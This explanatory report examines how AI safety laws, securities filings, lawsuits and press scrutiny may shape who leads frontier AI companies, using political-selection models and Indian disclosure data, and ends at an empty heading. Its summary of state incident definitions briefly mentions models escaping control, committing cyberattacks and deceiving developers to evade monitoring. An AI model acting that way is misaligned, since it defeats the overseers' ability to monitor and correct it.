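# How transparency demands on leaders of frontier AI companies affect who ends up leading them

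## Who leads frontier AI companies, and what are they asked to disclose?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. In the past few years, new laws in California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have required these companies to explain how they handle dangerous models and to report serious accidents. Companies listed on a stock market must disclose more, and lawsuits, reporters and campaign groups bring out much that no law covers. All of these are transparency demands, which are legal duties or public pressure to reveal information about a company or the people who run it.

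Transparency demands may affect who ends up in charge of frontier AI companies, though most argument about them concerns whether the public learns enough. The prospect of having old emails in the newspapers might deter people who would make careful chief executives as well as people with a lot to hide. Economists and political scientists have measured effects of this kind among politicians, and there is related evidence on company directors, bank risk officers and government scientists. How much of this evidence applies to AI companies depends first on who leads them and what those leaders have to disclose.

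### The people and the posts

The chief executives are few and mostly well known: Sam Altman at OpenAI, Dario Amodei at Anthropic, Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk at xAI. Safety leads, who run a company's work on assessing or reducing the dangers of its models, are harder to list. Their titles vary by company (OpenAI has had a head of preparedness, Anthropic a responsible scaling officer), and several people often share the work.

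Safety leads usually advise the chief executive, who makes the decision. *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) describes how this works at OpenAI. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards, and then Altman or a designated alternative decides whether the model is safe enough to release. A committee of the nonprofit that controls the company can still halt the release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

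People enter these posts by founding a company or by appointment, and they leave by resignation or dismissal. All four chief executives named above co-founded the company they run or its predecessor. Some of the companies grew out of disputes with others. Ough (2026) writes in *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* that Musk co-founded OpenAI before he became a bitter critic of Altman, and that former OpenAI staff started Anthropic because they thought Altman was commercialising AI too fast. Founders don't apply for the job, and no board vets them. Their companies are at first too small for most of the disclosure rules below to apply, so by the time the rules do apply, years later, they can affect only whether the founder stays. Most safety leads are appointed, as any successor to a founder would be, so the rules can matter from their first conversation with a recruiter.

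The power to dismiss a leader is less secure at these companies than it looks on paper. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. Staff revolted and investors pressed for his return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not to concerns about AI safety. At Anthropic, Stokel-Walker reports, the founders keep 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, though an independent trust can appoint four of the seven directors.

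### Two effects of being watched

Suppose a bus company starts publishing drivers' speeding records by name. Within a month the drivers slow down, because passengers and neighbours can look them up. This is a behaviour effect, in which the same people act differently because others are watching. Over the next two years some drivers leave for a haulage firm that publishes nothing, and different people apply for the vacancies. This is a selection effect, a change in which people seek, get, keep or leave a post. An inspector who knows only the average speed of the buses cannot tell the two effects apart, and would have to track individual drivers over time to do so.

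The direction of the selection effect is not obvious. The reckless drivers have the most to lose from the list and may quit first, which is presumably what the company hoped for. But a careful driver may hate being on a public list, with strangers arguing about the one afternoon she was late and hurried. Her exposure cost is what she loses by being open to public view, whether or not she has done anything wrong. Whether she puts up with it depends on her outside option, the best alternative she has to the job, and good drivers tend to have good alternatives.

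The contents of the list also matter. If the company had published only the fleet's total number of accidents, hardly any driver would have been more exposed. For AI companies, company-level disclosure covers the firm's models, safeguards, incidents or procedures. Person-level disclosure covers a named leader's pay, wealth, interests, conduct or individual decisions, and is more likely to put people off a job. AI safety laws plausibly produce almost entirely company-level disclosure, while leaders' personal exposure comes from securities law, the courts and the press. This hypothesis can be checked against the legal texts.

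### The AI safety laws

California's SB 53, whose enacted text is in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois followed with SB 315, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the state's House passed by 110 votes to none, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). The New York and Illinois laws both take effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the relevant document is the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that companies can sign and follow to help show they meet their duties under the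 EU's AI Act.

The three state laws have the same structure and much of the same wording. Each covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and reserves most duties for "large" developers, those with over $500 million in annual revenue. Each addresses catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The harm must come from the model giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

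A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it finds and handles such risks, and must publish any material change within 30 days, with its reasons. With each new model it must publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and how far outside evaluators took part. Roughly every three months it must send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. Then there are the incident reports, where the regimes differ most:

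| Rules | Deadline for reporting an incident | Who receives the report | Largest fine | Named people with a duty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Office of Emergency Services | $1 million per violation | None |
| RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | An office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Three contacts, one of whom answers official inquiries |
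| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | State emergency agency and attorney general | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Three contacts, and an outside auditor who signs |
| EU Code of Practice | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | EU AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Holders of certain posts, with no personal fine |

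In all three states, the developer has only 24 hours to warn a suitable authority, such as the police, if an incident puts someone in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The public will see the frameworks and the model reports, but not the incident reports, because all three legislatures exempted them from public-records requests. Officials will instead publish a yearly report with "anonymized and aggregated" information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. With so few companies at the frontier, readers may be able to guess which one an anonymous entry describes, but it would be much harder to guess who made the decision.

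The definition of a "critical safety incident" is also narrow. It covers tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and loss of control over a model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers catastrophic harm, and cases where a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. The definition seems to exclude a case where a model breaks into another company's computers and does a few million dollars of damage, but injures nobody and doesn't deceive its developer.

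SB 53 places no duty on any named person. Its fines fall on the developer, and only the state's attorney general can sue for them. The law mentions individuals mainly to protect them. An employee responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents, which presumably includes nearly every safety lead, may report dangers to the authorities, and the company may not retaliate. If such an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to an action such as dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken that action anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and share the complaints with officers and directors every quarter, excluding any officer or director whom a complaint accuses. Allegations against a named executive are therefore recorded, but they stay inside the company unless someone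 takes them further.

New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Unlike California's, it requires large developers to file a disclosure statement about the company itself and renew it every two years, with a $1,000 fine for each day of delay. A privately held developer must list everyone who owns 5% or more of it, or did so in the past five years. For a publicly traded developer the threshold is 50%, so in practice the list will usually be empty. This is about as close as the state laws come to person-level disclosure by a company's leaders. The codified text, in New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026), requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, but it does not require publication of the owners, and it keeps the details of the three contacts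 off the published list. One of those contacts must receive official inquiries, a duty that carries no responsibility for whether the answers are true.

Illinois copied the ownership list and the contacts, and added an annual independent audit. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* gives the start date as 1 January 2028, or 90 days after a developer first counts as large if that is later. Auditors must examine, among other things, the company's "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for compliance, which means judging whether the safety lead has any real power. The company must post a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report on its website within 30 days of receiving it. The report must list the people who carried out the audit, and the lead auditor must sign it. The lead auditor, who does not work for the company, is the only person the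 Illinois statute requires to certify anything by signature.

The European Code goes furthest in specifying posts. Companies that sign it must define who is responsible for what, and following a set pattern is enough to meet that commitment. In this pattern, a board committee or another independent body oversees how the company handles risk. Executives who run the activities that create risks, such as the head of research, are responsible for managing them. At least one other member of the executive management, such as a chief risk officer, supports and monitors the process and must not also be in charge of research or products. Somebody else, such as the head of internal audit, assures the board that the system works. The company must also give these people adequate staff, money, information and computing power. A safety lead would therefore be an executive with some independence from the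 people who want to ship the product, which might well make the post more attractive.

Under the Code, a company discloses information mainly to the EU's AI Office, which must keep it confidential. The office receives the unredacted safety framework and a full report on each model by the time the model goes on the market, though it can allow a short delay. The public gets summaries only as far as they are necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under a recital, reporting a serious incident "is not an admission of wrongdoing", which slightly reduces the risk to the person who reports it.

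Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties", according to ITPro's *The second enforcement deadline for the EU AI Act is approaching*, but it is still bound by the AI Act. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The European fine, set out in Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), is much larger than the American ones. A company with $10 billion in turnover risks up to $300 million under the AI Act and $1 million for a first violation in New York. The AI Office can also ask a company to restrict or withdraw a model. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues", according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, so large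 fines may be rare, and the company would pay them rather than its leaders.

### What a stock-market listing adds

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company must submit before it sells shares to the American public. Its shares began trading on 19 November. Two reports from the day of the filing illustrate the range of information disclosed. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, highlighted a company-level disclosure, $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already*, focused on a person-level one, the seven founders' shareholdings.

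American securities law requires disclosures about the individuals who lead and own listed companies. A listed company must publish the itemized pay of its chief executive, its finance chief and its three other best-paid executive officers. Young companies with modest revenue can disclose less by claiming "emerging growth" status, but Anthropic did not check that box on the form. A listed company must also publish how many shares each director and each of these top officers owns, and name every holder of more than 5%, regardless of the 50% figure in New York's AI law. It must describe dealings above $120,000 between the company and its directors, executives or their close relatives, and any bankruptcies, criminal convictions or securities sanctions in the past ten years that bear on a leader's integrity. Directors and senior officers must report most trades in the company's shares within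 two business days. Anyone can read these disclosures for free on a public website.

Company leaders can also be penalised personally. Directors and anyone who signs a registration statement may have to compensate investors for serious misstatements in it, unless they can show that they took reasonable care. After the company lists, its chief executive and finance chief must personally certify its financial reports. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, an executive who wilfully certifies a false report risks a fine of up to $5 million and up to 20 years in prison. The penalties in SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 are far less severe.

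However, securities law protects investors, and the disclosures it requires leave large gaps for readers who want to know about safety decisions. An outsider can learn how many shares Amodei owns, but Stokel-Walker notes that Anthropic's prospectus does not make it immediately clear who would have the last word on releasing a powerful but possibly dangerous model. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who takes the risk of human extinction from AI very seriously, complains in his close reading, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that the filing mentions that risk only briefly and plays it down. Someone less worried might find the same pages adequate, but few would say they explain how Anthropic's leaders make decisions about safety.

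The disclosure rules for departures have the same gap. A listed company has four business days to announce that its chief executive has left, and it need not give a reason. Had this rule applied to OpenAI in 2023, Altman would have been dismissed and reinstated before the first filing was due. The rule for directors is stricter. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must describe the disagreement and publish any letter the director wrote about it. If a safety lead resigns over the same disagreement, the company need not file anything unless the safety lead is also a director or one of the few top officers the rule covers.

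Hassabis runs a company owned by Alphabet, which is publicly traded, but the rules about executives cover the head of a subsidiary only if he also makes policy for the parent. A company with no publicly traded shares has to disclose almost none of this. Ellen Aprill, a tax law scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, said of OpenAI's governance that such companies are hard to judge because "they're not required to make very much public". One exception is that the nonprofit that controls OpenAI must file a public tax return listing the pay of its own directors and officers.

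### Courts, reporters and campaigners

The most personal disclosures so far have come from a lawsuit. In 2024 Musk sued OpenAI and Altman in federal court, accusing them of abandoning the nonprofit mission he had helped fund. In American civil cases, each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath before the trial, a stage known as discovery, and much of this material can become public. The public file in this case came to include 2017 entries from the private diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, in which he weighed whether to turn the nonprofit into a business and what he stood to gain. It also came to include testimony from Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, who had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors before Altman's dismissal, accusing Altman of lying to his executives and setting them against one another. In 2023 the board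 had told the public only that Altman was not "consistently candid", and the details emerged two years later through a rival's lawsuit.

Discovery can reach private papers such as diaries, which no legislature has asked AI executives to disclose. It is also less predictable than statutory disclosure. Someone offered a post at a frontier company can read SB 53, which has fewer than 7,000 words, in an evening and work out roughly how it will affect them. They cannot know who will sue in nine years' time or which of their notes will turn up. If exposure deters people from taking these posts, discovery probably deters them more than any of the duties above. It presumably also leads current executives to write less down.

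Reporters seek similar information, but rely on leaks rather than subpoenas. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of *Vox* revealed that OpenAI had pressed departing staff to promise never to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Altman said he had not known about the provision. Piper then published company documents that contained it and bore his signature. Within days, the story had shifted from the company's contracts to Altman's honesty. Campaign groups collect such material and keep it in circulation. In June 2025 the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project published the "OpenAI Files", a dossier on the company's governance with long passages on Altman's conduct and outside investments.

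Open letters have instead asked for information about companies. In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter welcomed recent calls by AI companies to let outside evaluators work inside them, and linked to posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Hassabis and Microsoft's Satya Nadella. Its conditions concern the independence of evaluators, who would examine AI systems, incidents and company practices, and their freedom to publish methods and findings. In October Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of the field, joined some 400 scientists in a letter calling for an international regulator. According to *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator* (Nichols, 2026), the letter also called for AI breaches to be made public,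 after several high-profile cybersecurity incidents. Existing law does not provide for this, because the states define incidents narrowly and keep the reports confidential. Neither letter's main demands cover executives' finances or private papers.

The hypothesis holds up well for chief executives. The AI safety laws bind companies and contain almost nothing about the person at the top, while securities law, discovery and the press expose that person's money, words and conduct. The hypothesis fits safety leads less well. Securities law mostly doesn't cover them unless they rank high enough to count as executive officers or own a lot of stock. Courts and reporters treat them as witnesses as often as targets, and the safety laws protect them more than they expose them.

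The two kinds of disclosure are also harder to separate when only one person holds a post. If an Illinois auditor reports in 2029 that a company's senior safety official lacks authority, people in the industry will know who that official is. The same is true of a chief executive who has the final say on releases, as Altman does under OpenAI's published rules. If a release goes badly wrong, informed readers will know whose decision it was even if the report names only the company and the model.

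## How can scrutiny change who takes a post?

Anyone with an offer to run safety at a frontier AI company, or to succeed its founder, has to weigh this kind of exposure against everything else about the job. Economists would treat the decision as a sum, in which a person accepts the post if

*w* + *v* − *e* − *qL* > *O*

Here *w* is the pay and *v* is the value the person places on the work, including any status and influence that come with it. The exposure cost, *e*, falls on everyone who holds the post, honest or not. *L* is what a person would lose if hidden misconduct came out, and *q* is the probability that it will, so *qL* is the expected loss, which is zero for someone with nothing to hide. *O* is the outside option. All of these have to be in the same units, such as dollars a year, which is difficult because few people could put a price on the privacy of their diary.

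Transparency demands mostly affect *e* and *q*. An investigator who checks executives' accounts for bribes raises *q*, which deters only people who take bribes. If a newspaper prints an executive's home address, it raises *e* and deters anyone who was already close to turning down the job. Most real demands raise both, including the asset disclosures that India and Russia require of their politicians.

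### A hundred candidates

Suppose 100 people would take a post if nobody were watching. Fifty are careful and 50 are careless, and 10 of the careful and 30 of the careless have something to hide. A new disclosure rule then makes the post worth 2 less to everyone, and a further 4 less to those with something to hide. Whether someone still wants the post depends on how far the pay and the value of the work exceeded their outside option before the rule (*w* + *v* − *O*).

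If the post was worth 3 to all of them, it is still worth 1 to people with nothing to hide, so they stay, but it is now worth -3 to people with something to hide, so they leave. The remaining group has 40 careful and 20 careless people, so the careful share rises from 50% to 67%. Supporters of disclosure usually have a case like this in mind.

Now suppose the post was worth only 1 to half of the careful people, perhaps because they have good jobs elsewhere. All 25 of them leave, because the burden of 2 that falls on everybody is more than the post was worth to them. They include 5 of the 10 careful people with something to hide, and the other 5 leave as well. That leaves 20 careful and 20 careless people, the same mix as before the rule. If the post was worth only 1 to every careful person, they all leave, and whoever gets the job is careless.

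| What the post was worth before the rule | Careful people left | Careless people left | Careful share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to everyone | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| 1 to half of the careful, 3 to everyone else | 20 | 20 | 50% |
| 1 to all the careful, 3 to all the careless | 0 | 20 | 0% |

Whether the rule favors careful people therefore depends on how carefulness correlates with people's outside options and with how much they mind exposure. The table varies only the outside options (or the value of the work), but a difference in how much they mind exposure would be just as harmful. If the post was worth 3 to everyone, but careful people minded publicity twice as much and lost 4 by it, all 50 of them would leave. If people with nothing to hide lost nothing under the rule, however, every row of the table would end with 40 careful and 20 careless people. The harm in this example comes entirely from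 the 2 that everybody loses.

The pool shrinks in every row, even the good one. This can matter even to a board that needs only one person and can reliably tell careful people from careless ones, because it wants other qualities too, and the best candidate in a smaller pool tends to be weaker. If ability is spread evenly from 0 to 1, the best of ten candidates averages about 0.91, and the best of four averages 0.80. The number of people who could plausibly run a frontier AI company is probably closer to ten than to a hundred.

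### What candidates want and what they give up

Careful and careless people may also want different things from a post. Besley (2005), in *Political Selection*, argued that institutions have a systematic influence on who rises to the top, and his model starts from people's motives. As Braendle and Stutzer (2017), in *Voters and Representatives*, describe it, pay attracts everyone, a sense of public service attracts good politicians, and "rents" attract bad ones. Rents are whatever an office holder can extract for private benefit, such as bribes. Besley combined these motives in an attractiveness ratio:

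(rents + pay) / (public service motivation + pay)

More good candidates enter politics when the ratio of pay plus rents to pay plus public service is smaller. If a post offers 2 in pay, 2 in rents and 6 in public service, the ratio is 4/8, or 0.5. If scrutiny cuts the rents to 1, the ratio falls to 0.375 and the mix of candidates improves.

If exposure burdens everyone equally, it works like a pay cut and can improve or worsen the mix of candidates. Taking 2 off the top and bottom of the original ratio gives 2/6, or 0.33, so the mix improves again. But if the post offers 6 in rents and 2 in public service, the ratio starts at 8/4, or 2, and the same burden raises it to 6/2, or 3. This applies Besley's argument about pay rises to a pay cut. Braendle and Stutzer explain that a pay rise lowers the average quality of politicians if public service is a stronger motive than rents for many citizens.

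Many people go into AI safety because they are worried about AI, so the field might tolerate a fair amount of scrutiny before the wrong people took over. This argument may deserve only limited weight, though, because scrutiny can also make the work less satisfying.

A safety lead who spends half her week with lawyers gets less of what she took the job for. Candidates' outside options matter too. Besley compares them using a ratio, defined in the lecture slides *The Elusive Quest for Good Politicians* as the outside options of good candidates divided by those of bad ones. The higher the ratio, the larger the share of bad politicians.

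Caselli and Morelli (2004), in *Bad politicians*, put outside options at the centre. In their model an able citizen earns *k* in private life and a less able one earns 1, with *k* greater than 1. Holding office is worth π, which covers pay, prestige and later earnings. Running for office costs φ, win or lose. If *P* is the chance of winning, an able person runs only if

*P*(π − *k*) ≥ φ

A less able person who can pass for an able one has the same chance of winning but gives up only 1, so they face an easier condition, *P*(π − 1) ≥ φ. These less able people are therefore keen to run whenever able people are willing to. Caselli and Morelli call this the comparative advantage of low-quality citizens. Dishonest people have a similar advantage because they steal more and so gain more from holding office.

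Voters in the model prefer able candidates but see only an imperfect signal of ability. Scrutiny would improve the signal, which would raise the quality of office holders. If half the population is able and the signal is right 80% of the time, at most 80% of office holders are able. At 90% accuracy, the maximum rises to 90%. But quality falls when running becomes more burdensome or holding office becomes less rewarding. A disclosure rule could easily have all three effects at once, and the model doesn't determine whether quality would rise or fall overall.

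Even perfect information about candidates may not give voters better leaders. Suppose office is worth 5, able people earn 3 in private life, and running costs 1. An able person who is sure to win gains 2 by taking office, which covers the cost, so able people run and voters choose them. If intrusive vetting raises the cost of running to 2.5, able people no longer run. Less able people, who earn only 1 in private life, gain 4 from office and still run. Voters then know exactly how able each candidate is, but they have no able candidate to choose. Caselli and Morelli cite a study by Fowler and McClure of an open congressional seat in New York in 1984, where one credible candidate after another decided not to run. This left the seat open to an extremist whom they would probably have beaten. Low pay and the cost of life in Washington seem to have deterred some of them.

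The problem can also reinforce itself, because the prestige of an office depends on who holds it and competent people dislike working among incompetent ones. Of two countries with identical laws and populations, one can therefore keep attracting good politicians while the other keeps attracting bad ones. Similarly, if a safety team's most careful members leave after an ugly leak, the post of safety lead could become less attractive to other careful people.

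A company's board can quickly raise its offer to make up for exposure, a remedy that parliaments mostly lack. In the model, politicians' rewards do not adjust to attract better people, and Caselli and Morelli found that American state legislatures changed their nominal salaries in only 41% of the state-years from 1980 to 1998. In the 100-candidate example, a pay rise of 2 would exactly offset the burden of exposure and bring back every careful person with nothing to hide, but it would still be at least 1 too small for people with something to hide. All three rows would then end at 67%. This works only if money can make up for exposure, and it may not for someone who fears for their family's safety.

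### When somebody else might do the job

In a large parliament, one member hardly affects the quality of government, so Caselli and Morelli could ignore how much candidates care about the result. But a company has only one chief executive, and a researcher who turns down a safety post may care a lot about who takes it instead. *Paying Politicians* (Messner and Polborn, 2003) models a single post. In the model, everyone benefits from the office holder's work, including people who could have done it themselves, and the best person who volunteers gets the job.

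A strong candidate can leave the post to somebody weaker, but a weak candidate's decision matters only if nobody better volunteers, so his alternative to serving is an empty post. In one of Messner and Polborn's examples, the post is unpaid, and everyone gets a benefit of 0 if it is empty, 1 if the weakest candidate serves, and up to 1.4 if one of the others does. Serving costs each candidate between 0.5 and 0.99 with 98% probability, and 2 otherwise. The weakest candidate volunteers whenever his cost is below 1, which is 98% of the time. A stronger candidate can therefore expect at least 0.98 if she stays at home, but at most 0.9 (1.4 − 0.5) if she serves. As a result, none of the stronger candidates ever volunteers, however many there are.

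Higher pay can make stronger candidates even less likely to take a post, because it makes weaker candidates more willing to serve and so makes it safer for a stronger one to leave the job to them. A large enough salary will still persuade the stronger candidate to serve.

By the same logic, a cost of coming forward sometimes helps. Messner and Polborn give an example with two candidates, who would provide benefits of 1 and 1.2. Serving costs each of them 0.5 with 90% probability, and 2 otherwise. If volunteering is free, the stronger candidate doesn't volunteer, because she would get 0.7 by serving and can expect 0.9 from her rival. If volunteering costs 0.1, a second outcome becomes possible, in which the stronger candidate volunteers whenever her cost of serving is low. The weaker one stays out because he would pay 0.1 for a 10% chance of a job worth 0.5 to him. The first outcome also remains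 possible, and the model doesn't determine which one occurs.

This free-riding happens only when people would rather leave a job to somebody else. People have fought hard to run frontier AI companies, so it seems unlikely there. It might happen with the job of leading safety at one, if a researcher wants the work done well but doesn't want to face lawsuits.

Messner and Polborn also consider a search committee that approaches candidates one at a time, which is close to what a board does. If it starts with the best candidate, she can decline and count on one of the others to accept. In the example with the 98% figures, the committee does better to ask her last. The weaker candidates turn the job down because they expect her to take it, and she accepts with 98% probability because her refusal would leave the post empty. A different order might be better with other numbers.

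*Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2016) used data on every municipal politician in Sweden and found that they were on average significantly smarter and better leaders than the population. This is some evidence against the prediction that free-riding and low outside options give less competent people an edge in entering politics, though both forces may still operate in Sweden and be outweighed by something else. *Progress and Perspectives in the Study of Political Selection* (Dal Bó and Finan, 2018) presents a model in which the quality of politicians depends critically on how the burden of running differs between candidates. The example of the 100 candidates shows the same thing, so nobody can work out the effect of scrutiny without knowing who minds it most.

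### When a party or a board does the choosing

Who takes a post depends on recruiters as well as candidates, and a recruiter may pass over the best people even when they are available. In *The Transparency of Politics and the Quality of Politicians*, Mattozzi and Merlo (2007) model a party that recruits politicians and find that more transparency lowers the average quality of its recruits. Transparency here means how much outsiders can observe about politics, such as how individual legislators vote or who gives money to whom. The finding is a theorem about a model, so it shows that transparency can have this effect, but not how often it does.

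*Mediocracy* (Mattozzi and Merlo, 2007) presents a companion model of how a party picks its recruits. The model shows how outsiders' knowledge can affect hiring, but it has no measure of transparency, so it does not derive the result above. One party competes for talent with many lobbying firms. Political skill is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the population and is useful in both politics and lobbying. The party knows each person's skill from watching them as volunteers and interns. The lobbying firms don't, but they can see whom the party hires.

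The lobbying firms reason that anyone the party has hired is probably about as good as its average recruit, so they would offer every recruit a wage based on that average. The party has to match the offer, so it pays all its recruits the same. If it hires somebody brilliant, the average goes up, the firms' offers go up with it, and the party must pay every recruit more. Above a certain level of skill, the extra money a recruit raises for the party does not cover the increase in everyone's wages. People with little skill raise less than the common wage. The party therefore hires from the middle, even though it could afford the best people and they would like to join.

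The middle range of skill that the party recruits from can be high or low. In one numerical example it runs from 0.76 to 0.94, and in another from 0.37 to 0.47, which is below the population's average of 0.5. The party recruits from the lower range when fundraising rises almost as steeply at high levels of skill as at low ones.

These results depend on the assumption that outsiders cannot see an individual's skill and have to guess it from the party's choices. If transparency let the lobbying firms see exactly how good each person was, the party could pay each recruit that person's own lobbying wage instead of a common wage, and a brilliant recruit would no longer make the others more expensive. Under the model's other assumptions, everyone raises more for the party than their own lobbying wage, so the party would want to hire everybody. Their average skill would be 0.5, down from 0.85 in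 the example with the higher range and up from 0.42 in the other. This extension is not in *Mediocracy* and it is crude (it leaves the lobbying firms with no staff), but it shows that transparency could bring in the best people and still lower the average, because it would make the worst people cheap enough to hire.

This account of recruitment is a poor fit for a company board choosing a chief executive, although Mattozzi and Merlo describe parties as "the political-sector analogues of firms in the market sector". A board fills one post and negotiates one salary, so a brilliant appointment does not raise the pay of a whole class of recruits. The party in *Mediocracy* also has no rival party. Mattozzi and Merlo defend this assumption on the grounds that people choose parties by ideology, and they note that organizations in most other sectors compete with each other for talent. Frontier AI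 companies certainly do, and a board that passes over the best candidate may soon have to compete with a company she runs.

The comparison works better for safety leads, because their employer can watch them work on unreleased models and outsiders mostly can't. When a company promotes one of them, rivals learn that she is good and may make her an offer. They would learn even more from a disclosure rule that attached her name to successful decisions. That raises *O* in the acceptance inequality for the people the company most wants to keep, and it may make the company slower to promote them.

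A later version of the theory drops the common wage. In *Mediocracy*, Mattozzi and Merlo (2015) show that two parties competing in an election may still choose mediocre recruits. As Braendle and Stutzer summarize it, a party relies on the efforts of its ordinary members and rewards their loyal service with nominations. If nominations go to stars, the members stop trying. A board might promote a dependable insider over a better outsider for much the same reason, with or without scrutiny.

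The recruiter in each of these models has nothing to fear from scrutiny. An AI company's directors do have reason to fear it, because a court may order them to hand over the emails in which they compared the candidates. They might therefore prefer someone whose appointment is easy to defend, such as a person with a conventional career and few recorded opinions, though that person would not necessarily be careful.

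## What happened when politicians were put under closer scrutiny?

In the example of the 100 candidates, a disclosure rule improved the pool if it hurt mainly people with something to hide, and could ruin it if it hurt everybody. Researchers can't easily observe which happens in practice, because nobody records why people decide not to stand for office, but they can look at who leaves and when. Politicians are the best group to study because there are thousands of them, they face elections at fixed times, and many governments have changed the rules on what they must reveal.

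### India: when growing wealth became visible

Since November 2003, after a court ruling, every candidate for a state or national seat in India has had to file a sworn statement of what they, their spouse and their dependants own and owe. The statement also lists the candidate's education, convictions and pending criminal cases. A false statement can lead to a fine, up to six months in prison or disqualification. Newspapers and watchdog groups publicise the figures.

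Indian states elect their legislatures about every five years, but not all in the same year. In *Financial disclosure and political selection*, Fisman, Schulz and Vig (2019) compared 11 states that voted in the 18 months before the disclosure rule took effect with 11 that voted in the 18 months after. Each state's electoral cycle had fixed its election date well before anyone knew about the rule. The two groups also had similar literacy, income, turnout and corruption.

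Because of this accident of timing, legislators in the later group who wanted to stand again around 2008 had to file their second statement, which anyone could compare with the first to see how much richer they had become in office. Legislators in the earlier group were filing their first statement, which showed only how rich they were at the time.

The first round of disclosure had no effect on the share of legislators who stood again. In the second round, the share fell by 13 percentage points from a base of about 75%, so roughly one in six of those who would have stood did not. In both rounds, candidates who had come second in the previous election were as likely to stand again as before. Fisman and colleagues found the same difference when they looked only at elections won by less than 5% of the vote, where winners and runners-up were presumably much alike.

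Only winners left, and only once the public could see how their wealth had changed while they held power. A dislike of financial publicity would have given winners and losers the same reason to withdraw as soon as the first form was due, and so would a criminal record, which that form already revealed. Fisman and colleagues concluded that these incumbents left to avoid arousing suspicions of corruption. The fall in incumbents running again was also steeper in states with a worse reputation for corruption.

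People who fear suspicion of corruption are not always corrupt. A legislator whose family land tripled in value during a property boom would face the same awkward headlines as one who took bribes, and the election data don't show which of them was corrupt. The study also covers only people who had already run for office and finished first or second, so it leaves out, for example, a doctor who considered entering politics in 2004 but stayed in medicine after looking at the form.

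The most obvious rival explanation for the fall is that India redrew its constituencies at about the same time and first held elections on the new boundaries in 2008. Incumbents may have been reluctant to face unfamiliar voters. But the fall was very similar in 606 constituencies that changed relatively little, and runners-up faced the new boundaries too.

At the next election, the share of incumbents standing again rose almost to its old level. This looks like a one-time departure of legislators who minded disclosure, with people who minded it less replacing them. If people had instead started serving a single term, taking what they could and leaving before their second disclosure form was due, the share should have stayed low. Fisman and colleagues call this only suggestive, because a general rise in the number of incumbents standing again could have hidden a lasting fall.

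### What the banknotes added

A politician can leave things off the form. On 8 November 2016 the Indian government announced that all 500 and 1,000 rupee notes would become invalid at midnight, and gave people 50 days to exchange or deposit them. People deposited about 90% of the old notes in banks. Politicians who had kept undeclared wealth in cash now had to put it somewhere that left a record.

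Ten states were due to hold their third election under the disclosure rule around this time. Five voted in April or May 2016, before the announcement, and five in February or March 2017, after it. The share of incumbents standing again was about 12 percentage points lower in the states that voted afterwards. As before, there was no difference among runners-up.

The form was the same before and after, so the burden of exposure should not have changed much, but hidden misconduct had become more likely to come out. The banknote episode is therefore better evidence than the original rule that hidden money drove the exits. However, ten states is a small sample. Losing their cash may also have made it harder for incumbents to pay for a campaign. That should have hurt runners-up too, but perhaps less if incumbents had more cash to lose.

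### Why votes are a weak measure of quality

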